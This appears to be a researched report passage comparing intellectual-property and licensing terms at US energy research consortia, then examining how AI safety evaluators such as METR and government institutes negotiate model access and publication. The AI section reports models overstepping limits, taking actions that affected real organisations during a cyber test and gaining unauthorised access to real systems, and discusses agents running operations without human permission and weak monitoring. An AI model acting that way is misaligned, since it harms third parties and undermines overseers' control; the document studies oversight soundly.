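The hubs survived, and on 18 September 2018 the U.S. Department of Energy announced JCESR's renewal, with another $120 million over five years (*Department of Energy Announces $120 Million for Battery Innovation Hub*, 2018). JCESR moved further towards basic science. In its first term it had planned to build two prototypes, one for cars and one for the grid. It now aimed to design batteries "from the bottom up", starting with the behaviour of atoms and molecules.

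JCESR's second-term team had 20 partners: six national laboratories, 13 universities and one private company, so at least two of the three original companies had left. The slides don't name the company. It may have been the research arm of United Technologies, which received JCESR funding in the first term and, as part of Raytheon, held a joint workshop with JCESR on electric aircraft in 2022.

Johnson Controls may have moved to affiliate status, the looser form of membership. A map in the slides shows it among affiliates such as Duracell and Cummins, but JCESR's affiliates page does not list it.

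The companies did not publish their reasons for leaving, but the change in research seems a more likely explanation than the lack of guaranteed exclusive rights. They had accepted that condition in 2012, when JCESR was promising prototypes they might manufacture. The later research on how ions move through liquids and solids had less to offer Johnson Controls, whatever the IP terms.

Affiliates remained part of the programme in the second term, when JCESR described them on its partnership page as "critical to achieving its vision and mission". According to the 2023 slides, there were more than 100 of them in 26 states and three countries. Companies were apparently still willing to follow the research when they no longer wanted to conduct it or were no longer invited to. JCESR held 13 regional events between 2013 and 2019, and scientific workshops after that.

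### The hubs of 2024

The U.S. Department of Energy invited proposals for new battery hubs in January 2023 and on 3 September 2024 announced the two it had chosen. Its *Department of Energy Announces $125 Million for Research to Enable Next-Generation Batteries* had called for research into new chemistries, materials and designs. Each hub can receive up to $62.5 million over five years, about half of what JCESR received for each of its terms.

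Argonne leads the Energy Storage Research Alliance, with Berkeley Lab and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory as co-leaders. The alliance began with three national laboratories, 12 universities and nearly 50 senior researchers, according to Berkeley Lab's *New National Energy Storage Hub Will Enable Transformative Battery Advancements* (2024). No company is a member, though the University of Chicago's *Argonne National Laboratory to lead national energy storage hub* mentions industry as a partner in training future battery workers.

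Stanford University and the SLAC laboratory lead the other hub, the Aqueous Battery Consortium. It is trying to make a cheap grid battery with an electrolyte that is mostly water. Its 15 members are 12 universities, SLAC and the research laboratories of the US Army and Navy. Two of its leaders, Yi Cui and Linda Nazar, were lead scientists at JCESR.

Companies have no seats in the consortium either. Stanford University's *Scientists seek to invent a safe, reliable, and cheap battery for electricity* (2024) describes a technology review board that provides commercial advice, led by Ira Ehrenpreis, an investor and Tesla director. Cui, the consortium's director, founded a publicly traded battery company. Excluding companies from membership didn't remove every commercial interest. A director's outside business can create a conflict of interest, as a corporate partner can, and a membership agreement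 might not cover it.

Neither hub has corporate members, so neither needs to negotiate a waiver or an exclusive option before starting work. But they also lack a manufacturer committed to telling the researchers what a usable battery would require, as Johnson Controls did at JCESR. A company that wants an invention from either hub will probably have to approach the institution that owns it or handles its licensing. The two hubs' launch announcements do not mention a patent pool or an affiliate programme like JCESR's.

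Both hubs could run until 2029 if Congress keeps funding them. The Aqueous Battery Consortium has already reported a battery in which the metals form their own electrodes when needed. According to an estimate on its *News & Events* page, the battery could store up to six times as much energy as existing zinc-manganese batteries and last almost four times as long.

### The Energy Transition Network

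The University of Chicago, which runs Argonne for the department, offers companies another way to take part through its Energy Transition Network, started in 2024. *The Energy Transition Network* (2024), the university's leaflet for prospective members, describes it as a "pre-competitive environment" for the whole energy supply chain. The network is a university programme, not a hub, but it has close ties to Argonne. Shirley Meng, one of its two directors, was chief scientist of Argonne's energy storage centre when the network launched.

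The first corporate members were the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific, the battery developer SES AI and MTI Corporation. Three smaller firms, Ensurge Micropower, UNIGRID Battery and South 8, joined in June 2025. *Coalition to advance battery technologies adds new industry members*, from the UChicago Pritzker School of Molecular Engineering, quotes two of them on what they hoped to gain. Ensurge hoped to speed up its work on materials, recruit staff and use AI in battery manufacturing, and South 8 wanted access to research, computing methods and "top talent".

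Members can attend events, recruit students, work with individual professors and place one of their scientists at the university as a visiting fellow. They can also form joint research teams with the university and get help bringing inventions to market. This is more than JCESR's affiliates received, and it resembles the membership package the bioenergy institute gave up.

The network was still recruiting in 2026. The University of Chicago's leaflet *The Energy Transition Network* (2026) repeats most of the offer in the earlier leaflet, though it may be a draft, since it has dummy Latin text in place of a testimonial. Neither leaflet states a price or who would own a joint invention. Members evidently sign a contract, because a university job advertisement on AcademicJobs mentions membership agreements. A company would need to see that contract, and probably negotiate a separate one for any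 joint research, to know what rights it would get.

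## Evidence on exclusive rights, licensing and secrecy

Most of the evidence on which contract terms work best for research centres comes from the centres themselves. Economists, survey researchers and government auditors have studied public research agreements more independently, but they have rarely been able to compare the effects of different terms.

### The Energy Department's comparison

In 2014 the U.S. Department of Energy began holding workshops for the leaders of research consortia and asked them to write case studies of their own organisations. It published eight of these, with summary tables, as a supplement to its *Quadrennial Technology Review 2015*. The table below compares the consortia's IP terms and adds some details from their other published accounts. SEMATECH, the chipmakers' consortium, appears only in an earlier version of the department's comparison.

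| Consortium | Who owns the results | Who licenses them | Exclusive rights for companies | What companies pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Capture Simulation Initiative | Laboratories and universities together | One lead laboratory | None listed | No fee |
| Reactor simulation hub (CASL) | The member that created them | Oak Ridge, for the four main owners | None | Staff time, software and data |
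| Bioenergy institute (JBEI) | The inventor's employer | Berkeley Lab | Negotiable, often through a paid option | Their own projects and options |
| Battery hub (JCESR) | The inventor's employer | Argonne | None promised in advance | Partners share research costs; no fee listed for affiliates |
| Critical-materials hub (CMI) | Usually the inventor's employer | Not stated | Six-month option to negotiate a licence | Partners give money or research; affiliates pay a small fee |
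| Carmakers' battery consortium (USABC) | The battery company | The battery company | The battery company owns the rights | At least half the project's cost |
| Engine consortium | The companies | Each owner | Set in separate contracts | No fee listed |
| Power-grid cybersecurity centre | Not stated | Varies; some software is open source | Not stated | Not stated |
| SEMATECH | Berkeley Lab | Berkeley Lab | Could request an exclusive licence for one use | The cost of the research |

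Four of the centres had one laboratory handle licensing for several owners, although the centres' ownership rules differed. SEMATECH, which was paying for the research, had the strongest claim to exclusivity among the companies that did not own the inventions.

### Shared ownership of carbon-capture software

The Carbon Capture Simulation Initiative had the most unusual terms. From 2011 to 2016, five national laboratories and five universities wrote software to help companies design equipment for capturing carbon dioxide, with about $50 million from the department. Under their IP management plan, the laboratories and universities jointly owned everything they developed in the project, so a programmer at one laboratory could improve code from another without first working out who owned which part.

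The five laboratories agreed to split any royalties equally after an administration fee, regardless of how much of the code each had written. The universities, which worked as subcontractors, would apparently receive nothing. The earlier version of the comparison describes an equal split among all "parties", but the later, more detailed one names only the laboratories. An equal split is easier to accept when nobody expects much income, and the industry this software was meant for hardly existed.

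One laboratory led the licensing. If it had not licensed the software for distribution within five years of the project's end, each of the other laboratories could offer its own non-exclusive licences. This protected the members if the lead laboratory lost interest, which is a risk for any centre with a single licensor.

About 20 companies sat on an advisory board. They paid no fee, but each promised 10 to 20 working days a year, which together equalled roughly the time of one or two full-time employees. They could try the software free for 18 months if they reported in detail on what worked and what didn't, and good feedback earned them another 18 months. A company owned whatever it created with the software and did not have to share it. Some open-source licences require users to publish their changes, so this reassured companies that worried about "contaminating" their own code.

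The initiative released its first version in 2012, a year early, because companies wanted to use it. Its managers gave the IP plan much of the credit for how well the researchers worked together. There is less evidence that the plan helped with sales. A software company, Process Systems Enterprise, won federal money in 2015 to plan a commercial version, but its proposal for the next phase failed in 2016.

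### The limits of self-written cases

The people who wrote these accounts wanted their centres to look successful, and some were hoping for more federal money. The department and outside experts reviewed the drafts, but inconsistencies remained. The carbon-capture case study lists twelve companies with trial licences in one place and nine in another. JBEI counted 68 licensed technologies in the summary table but 23 licence or option agreements in its case study, presumably because one agreement can cover several technologies.

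The larger problem, which better editing would not fix, is that the department chose the consortia partly for their results, since its earlier version described them as "successful". Readers of the comparison therefore cannot tell whether failed consortia also used a single licensor.

The consortia also differed in much more than their IP terms. The carmakers' consortium funded batteries that its own members wanted to buy, while many companies on the carbon-capture board had no immediate plans to capture carbon. The batteries would probably still have sold better if the two consortia had swapped IP plans. One example of each arrangement is not enough to separate the effect of the contract from the effect of the market.

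The department seemed aware of this. It warned that the lessons might not apply to other kinds of consortium and suggested experiments to find out which methods of technology transfer work and why.

Researchers who compare many companies or laboratories can avoid some of these problems, but selection can bias their results. Companies choose the projects they join, so if a company does well after signing an agreement, the agreement may have helped or the company may have picked a promising project. Selection affects some of the findings below much more than others.

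### Do exclusive rights bring inventions to market?

During the Second World War, a federal commission argued that "what is available for exploitation by everyone is undertaken by no one". It thought manufacturers would not invest heavily in a product under a non-exclusive licence. In 1947 the Justice Department took the opposite view, that the public should not have to pay a private monopoly for technology the public had already financed. The laws of the 1980s largely adopted the commission's view.

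Jaffe and Lerner (2001), in *Reinventing public R&D*, compared patenting at each of 23 Energy Department laboratories and research centres before and after 1987, roughly when the department began to take technology transfer seriously. They used contract numbers and inventors' addresses to trace the 6,479 patents in a departmental database, linking 3,185 to a particular laboratory and another 1,771 to the laboratories in general. Their comparison allowed for changes in research budgets and for national trends in each technical field.

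They estimate that patenting was about 50 percent higher from 1987 onwards, although an exact conversion of their logarithmic estimate gives about 67 percent. Successful applications rose from about 200 in 1981 to more than 450 in 1993, even though research spending fell. The new patents received citations at about the same rate as the old ones, which suggests that the laboratories were not just patenting weaker ideas. By contrast, the citation rate of university patents fell sharply when universities began to patent more in the 1980s.

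The selection problem largely does not affect this finding, because it comes from comparing the same laboratories over time and does not depend on which companies joined which projects. However, the policy changed for all the laboratories at about the same time, so anything else that happened around 1987 could have contributed to the result.

Patenting an invention does not mean it will become a product, however, and Jaffe and Lerner did not compare similar inventions under exclusive and non-exclusive licences. Their figures for 1996 show 82 exclusive licences from the laboratories and 662 non-exclusive ones, so many companies were willing to do without exclusivity. But the laboratories did not assign the two types at random. Lawrence Livermore often encouraged companies to accept non-exclusive licences to avoid accusations of favouritism, and companies probably pushed hardest for exclusivity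 when an invention needed a large investment.

The Idaho laboratory's experience shows that commercialisation depends on much more than the licence. In the mid-1990s a new contractor, led by Lockheed, gave up several million dollars of its management fee in return for 20 percent of the first $1 million of licensing income, 30 percent of the next million and 35 percent after that. The laboratory produced one start-up in the three years to 1994 and ten in 1996 alone. The contractor's team had also brought in a $10 million venture fund, training for would-be founders and experienced sales staff, so the increase cannot be attributed to the royalty share alone.

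Some of the Idaho founders were stuck because the laboratory wanted proof that they had enough money before it would grant a licence, and investors wanted to see the licence before they would provide the money. An exclusive licence was probably essential for these founders. Lockheed had earned only about $130,000 from its share by late 1997, a few percent of what it had given up.

*Public science and public innovation* (2011), a later study of patenting at national laboratories, also found that financial incentives and spending on technology transfer increased patenting. There is fairly good evidence that laboratories patent more when they have an incentive and the staff to do it, but much weaker evidence on whether a company needs exclusive rights to turn a patented invention into a product.

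### Do CRADAs increase companies' own research?

Adams, Chiang and Jensen (2003), in *The Influence of Federal Laboratory R&D on Industrial Research*, studied 220 company laboratories that worked with federal laboratories. They belonged to 115 firms that made chemicals, machinery, electrical equipment or motor vehicles. The company laboratories with a CRADA patented more, spent more of their companies' own money on research and put more resources into working with the federal laboratory. Without a CRADA, working with a federal laboratory made little difference to a company's patenting and mainly increased government-funded research.

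Adams and his colleagues suggest that CRADAs do more for companies because they require effort from both sides. This is plausible and fits JBEI's experience with Total, which sent its own scientists to work in the laboratory.

Selection bias is a serious problem here. The study avoids one form of it by leaving out companies that never deal with federal laboratories. But a company is more likely to negotiate a CRADA when it already thinks a project is promising, and it might have spent more on that project anyway. The association between CRADAs and company research is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that CRADAs caused the increase.

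The number of CRADAs is a poor measure of companies' commitment, because it depended heavily on federal money. Jaffe and Lerner report one active CRADA at the Energy Department's laboratories in 1990 and 1,677 in 1996. In 1994 the department gave Livermore $55 million for such projects. Livermore carried out almost 200 over a few years, most of them small, and its managers came to feel that the projects were distracting staff from the laboratory's main work.

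Congress cut the funding in 1995, and by 1997 the department's laboratories had only 749 active CRADAs. *Several Factors Have Led to a Decline in Partnerships at DOE's Laboratories* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, tried to explain the drop. Companies still paid for work they badly wanted. For example, Intel, Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices were contributing $250 million over three years to a project on printing computer chips at Livermore and two other laboratories.

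### Does company money delay publication?

The best-known evidence on secrecy comes from medicine and biology rather than energy. In *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (1997), David Blumenthal and colleagues surveyed 2,167 researchers at the American universities that received the most federal health funding. About a fifth had delayed publishing some results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Their reasons included applying for patents, protecting a scientific lead and slowing the spread of results they did not want known.

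Researchers with industry support had 1.34 times the odds of reporting such a delay as similar colleagues without it. For those commercialising their own research, the odds were about three times as high. A university's own interest in a patent may therefore delay publication more than a company's sponsorship does. A rule that limits only the sponsor's review period would not address that cause of delay.

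Dirk Czarnitzki, Christoph Grimpe and Andrew Toole similarly found in *Delay and Secrecy* (2015) that German academics with industry sponsorship were more likely to report both delayed publication and results that stayed secret.

Selection could also explain part of this, because companies tend to sponsor research that is close to a product, and such research would lead to more patent applications whoever paid for it. Surveys also rely on scientists to admit withholding results, which some may be reluctant to do. The contracts Washburn reviewed don't depend on such admissions, but they show only the delays sponsors could impose.

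A publication delay for a patent ends once the researchers have filed the application, but a delay because the sponsor dislikes the results could continue indefinitely. A fixed deadline for the sponsor's review would therefore matter more in AI safety research, where there is often nothing to patent, than in battery research.

### Slow contracts at the national laboratories

Complaints about slow contracting go back almost to the first CRADAs. In the early 1990s, GAO found that the Army and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) let their laboratories sign these agreements with little supervision from headquarters, while the Energy Department kept tight central control. According to Jaffe and Lerner, the laboratory first reviewed a proposal, headquarters then screened proposals, typically once a year, and officials negotiated the contract and the details of the work only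 after that. A company that just missed the annual screening could lose most of a year before negotiations began, and some companies waited many years for an exclusive licence.

The process later became less centralised, but the complaints continued. In 2009, officials at all 17 of the department's laboratories told Congress's auditors that the required terms could cause difficulties for partners, and sometimes slowed negotiations or deterred companies. Congress then ordered a review of the laboratories, in which Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues (2015) concluded that the laboratories had not realised their full potential. They found that costs, complicated contracts and long waits for approval could be significant barriers, particularly for small businesses.

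GAO's *Improved Performance Planning Could Strengthen Technology Transfer* (2021) identifies several terms that can complicate negotiations, including the manufacturing condition, the government's free licence and the march-in right. However, NIST officials said companies generally worried less about march-in when they learned that no agency had ever used it. Companies must also protect the government and the laboratory's contractor from legal claims over resulting products, and some are unwilling or unable to do so.

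Three of the outsiders GAO interviewed also worried about background IP. They feared that a company that brought an idea to the laboratory and developed it further there would have to share the rights to it with the government.

Most laboratories and department offices told GAO that disagreements over terms often delayed deals but rarely stopped them. These answers probably make the barriers look smaller than they are, because of the selection problem described earlier. A laboratory will remember a long negotiation but may never hear from a company that read the standard terms and gave up. GAO also held 50 interviews with people at the department and its laboratories, but spoke to only 20 representatives of universities, non-profits and companies.

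The department has tried several remedies. It worked with the laboratories on a library of pre-approved clauses for lawyers to use. It let laboratories agree on a master description of routine work and then quickly start new projects under it. It also created the Agreement for Commercializing Technology, a contract that gives a laboratory's contractor more freedom to negotiate. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory said it could not have formed partnerships with two large corporations without this contract.

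In *Enhancing National Laboratory Partnership and Commercialization Opportunities*, a study commissioned by Argonne, Palmintera (2016) suggested that a laboratory could set up a separate non-profit organisation to deal with companies, as many universities do. The non-profit could act faster and take on some of the legal risk. Berkeley Lab and Los Alamos already had affiliated organisations of this kind, but Palmintera regarded them as experiments.

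Department officials told GAO that simpler approval procedures had reduced review time. The effect on companies is difficult to check. In 2021 the department was collecting 79 measures of technology transfer, but it had not ranked them or linked them to its goals. GAO recommended setting measurable targets and tracking them with a small number of measures, and the department agreed.

Three years later GAO found a similar gap. *Actions Needed to Assess U.S. Manufacturing Policy and Protect Technology* (2024) reports that the department had no way to measure whether the manufacturing rule it tightened in 2021 was increasing American manufacturing or making companies less willing to develop its inventions. Laboratories and universities feared that the tighter rule would put off licensees. Because the rule changed for nearly everyone at once, a before-and-after comparison like Jaffe and Lerner's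 might have been possible. GAO recommended that the department evaluate the policy, and the department agreed.

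## Access and confidentiality in AI safety testing, 2023 to 2026

Secrecy in energy research usually protects an invention until its owner can patent or sell it. Safety tests of AI models usually produce a judgement about a company's product rather than anything to patent, and the company may not want the public to read that judgement. A frontier AI developer and an outside evaluator therefore mainly need to agree on what the evaluator may see and what it may publish.

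Britain and the United States each set up a government institute in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced AI, and both institutes went on to test models before release. Developers have also given model access to private evaluators, most prominently METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley. Most of this access has been voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the terms can usually refuse them.

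### What an evaluator needs

Anyone can pay to test a released model, but the public version normally refuses dangerous requests. An evaluator measuring how well the model could break into a company's network needs a version without those safeguards. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by the American developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute had such a version when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Developers also use some models internally before release, when an evaluator limited to public models cannot test them.

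Evaluators need to know about the company as well as the model. Testing a model does not show who monitors it when it works on the company's own software, or how often it has misbehaved there. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as training details, was commercially sensitive. Anthropic's approach is to show this material to evaluators and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

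That only works if the evaluator is free to publish. Otherwise the evaluator can help the company find faults, but the public has to rely on the company's account of how serious they were.

Anthropic also wants evaluators to be expert and independent, with no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Operational independence is hard to achieve, because evaluators need the developer's goodwill to keep testing an unreleased model.

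### The American consortium

In November 2023 NIST, part of the US Commerce Department, invited organisations to join a consortium attached to its new US AI Safety Institute, and received more than 600 letters of interest. Members joined by signing a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). SC Magazine reported that OpenAI and Anthropic joined in February 2024. METR is also a member.

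NIST wanted the members to develop better ways to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy, and promised that the work would be "open and transparent". It referred applicants to the CRADA for the IP provisions. The usual statutory protections for trade secrets and commercially sensitive results apply.

These protections might reassure a company that contributes data, but they do little to get an unreleased model tested. Members can contribute expertise or products instead, so a developer could belong to the consortium for years without showing anyone a new model. Members of the engine makers' consortium similarly shared early research but kept their products to themselves.

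NIST has published more specific data clauses for its testing programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Under the *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, a template contract, a company lets NIST's testers use its AI application. NIST may use the company's proprietary software and data only for the research described in an appendix, but the application's replies to the testers count as non-proprietary. This division seems sensible, because the public needs to see any dangerous advice an application gives, and the company can still keep its software secret.

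The consortium is now called the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST says much of the earlier work will continue, but the consortium's aims now include investment and "economically beneficial adoption". PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* lists topics ranging from evaluation methods and cybersecurity to agriculture. Existing members do not have to reapply, though NIST may ask them to sign amendments. An organisation that cannot legally sign a CRADA may be able to join under a different agreement.

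### The American testing agreements

The institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. These gave it access to both companies' new models before and after public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). The institute would assess the models' capabilities and risks, and help develop ways to reduce those risks.

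After the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on data whose owners don't want to share it. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes joint research on evaluations in which the model, the data or the test must stay confidential. Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret because a developer that obtained them in advance could train a model to answer them, and a good score would then mean little. With suitable software, a developer might run an evaluator's test on its own model without either side seeing what the other had supplied.

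In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and dismissed him within days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that his successor, Chris Fall, had also left. The centre has since taken the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. The head of NIST is also its acting director. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November.

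The centre still belongs to the Commerce Department, but its staff now answer informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

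The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on its work. Congress began asking why in August. It is unclear whether the White House played a part. The Commerce Secretary reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre in about April, but that does not show why publication stopped.

### The unpublished framework

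An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced American models. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the government had finished the framework by early August. The tests check whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order envisaged government access to models up to 30 days before release.

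Lawfare doubts that the system is really voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of another model at the government's request. Developers that have seen this may hesitate to refuse a voluntary test.

In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework itself. Outside researchers therefore can't check whether the tests are any good, and the public can't know what result would lead the government to delay a model.

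### Britain's access

Like its American counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. Since it was created in 2023, leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models before release. It has much more money than the American institute and has continued to publish.

The institute's test of Mythos 5 illustrates both its access to models and its publication of findings. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic had disabled the model's cyber safeguards, and the institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as was then its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published an incident report on 4 August 2026, although the episode embarrassed both it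 and Anthropic. It no longer connects such tests to the internet by default. In October, the institute and Anthropic each published a further investigation.

Outside testing can create its own risks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner, which had connected the models to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found the fourth case only because it was collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator, and noticed a set that its first search had missed.

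Britain's access to new models depended on the US government as well as on the developers. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) summarised the reporting by Politico and Bloomberg in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, headed by Cairncross. A senior official said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and added that the developers were American companies.

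Anthropic seems to have complied. It did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration was again letting developers share models with Britain before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The president's representatives and the two companies did not immediately comment to Reuters, which wrote the story. The restriction had been public for less than three weeks, but it showed that the arrangement was fragile, because no agreement between the institute and Anthropic can bind the American government.

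### METR's agreements with developers

METR has described its terms in more detail than either government institute. It has no official powers and relies on companies for much of what it studies, so its experience is probably the best guide to what an evaluator can get by negotiation.

METR's early reviews of Anthropic checked the company's written arguments. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the draft report both with and without redactions, so it could see what Anthropic planned to leave out. In March 2026, for a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) combined its own tests with non-public evidence from Anthropic.

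A review in May was more critical. Anthropic had argued, partly on the basis of a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) thought the survey was weak evidence because few people had taken part and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the absence of any public reports of the model automating a key field. An evaluator that can run its own tests can reach a conclusion without relying on the company's evidence.

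METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI inside their own companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw text in which the model reasons before it answers, and shared information on how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on what could become public, and then wrote a joint public report.

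METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started to run small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made those operations very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report, although METR sent them a draft a week before publication. Earlier arrangements had sometimes required METR to submit its reports for approval.

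The companies still had considerable power over the result:

- Any of them could withdraw without public notice, for any reason, until it approved the release of its information.
- Each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information. METR mentioned this only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

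METR disclosed all this itself and said it stood by its conclusions. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions, such as how hard to resist redactions. The most serious weakness is probably the companies' right to leave silently, because if those with the most to hide drop out, the ones that remain will make the industry look safer than it is.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

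Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. The redacted public version, *Risk Report* (2026), supports this conclusion with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe in most cases.

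On 20 October, METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

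The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. The reviewers concluded from these examples that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omission made little difference to the overall conclusion, which rested on the models' limited abilities. A similar omission would matter much more for a stronger model, for which the safeguards might be the main protection.

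Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. This is good evidence that Anthropic behaved well here. But the veto was a step back from the pilot earlier in the year, and a company under more pressure might have used it. The university contracts that Washburn reviewed similarly often gave sponsors rights they may never have used.

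METR had agreed to do that review before Anthropic offered it better terms. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access", and on 5 November METR published the first results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information.

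METR saw far more evidence this time, but much less of it became public. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed information could have helped other AI developers move faster. That is a commercial reason, but also a safety reason for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly, and an outsider can't tell which mattered more. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the information.

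METR also reviewed the August report's section on the same subject, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that Anthropic's July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, pointed out a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In public, Anthropic described AI's effect on the pace of its research as large but short of a doubling. In private, its central estimate was just below a twofold increase. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but as METR suggested, "roughly two" would have told readers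 more.

### Is METR independent enough?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised employee-like access in September, comparing embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thought the comparison was badly wrong because a bank cannot remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

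METR has some protection against financial pressure. It is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, though it acknowledges that developers have given it access and tokens, the units they use to measure model usage. It has also been willing to criticise Anthropic's evidence, as the May and October reviews show. But it has no answer to the point about authority, and hiring more staff or setting stricter rules on friendships would not change that.

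Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raised a different problem. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with established standards, but there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Evaluators therefore have to use their own judgement, which others cannot improve on without seeing the evidence. METR's November assessment, published six weeks later, supports this argument. METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material, so other scientists' opinions would have been especially useful.

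### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also needs employees who are willing to talk to it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals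 had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts do not entirely contradict each other, because a company can authorise a researcher to talk to an evaluator and still have rules about what to share and how. Without seeing the rules and the messages, outsiders can't judge whether the three broke the rules or whether OpenAI applied them fairly. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR. An evaluator's contract with a company is less useful if staff are afraid to share what they know.

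### The White House accord and its auditors

In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their commitments included working with independent external auditors or evaluators. President Trump said he wanted "tremendous self-policing".

The accord set no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the president's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire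 auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

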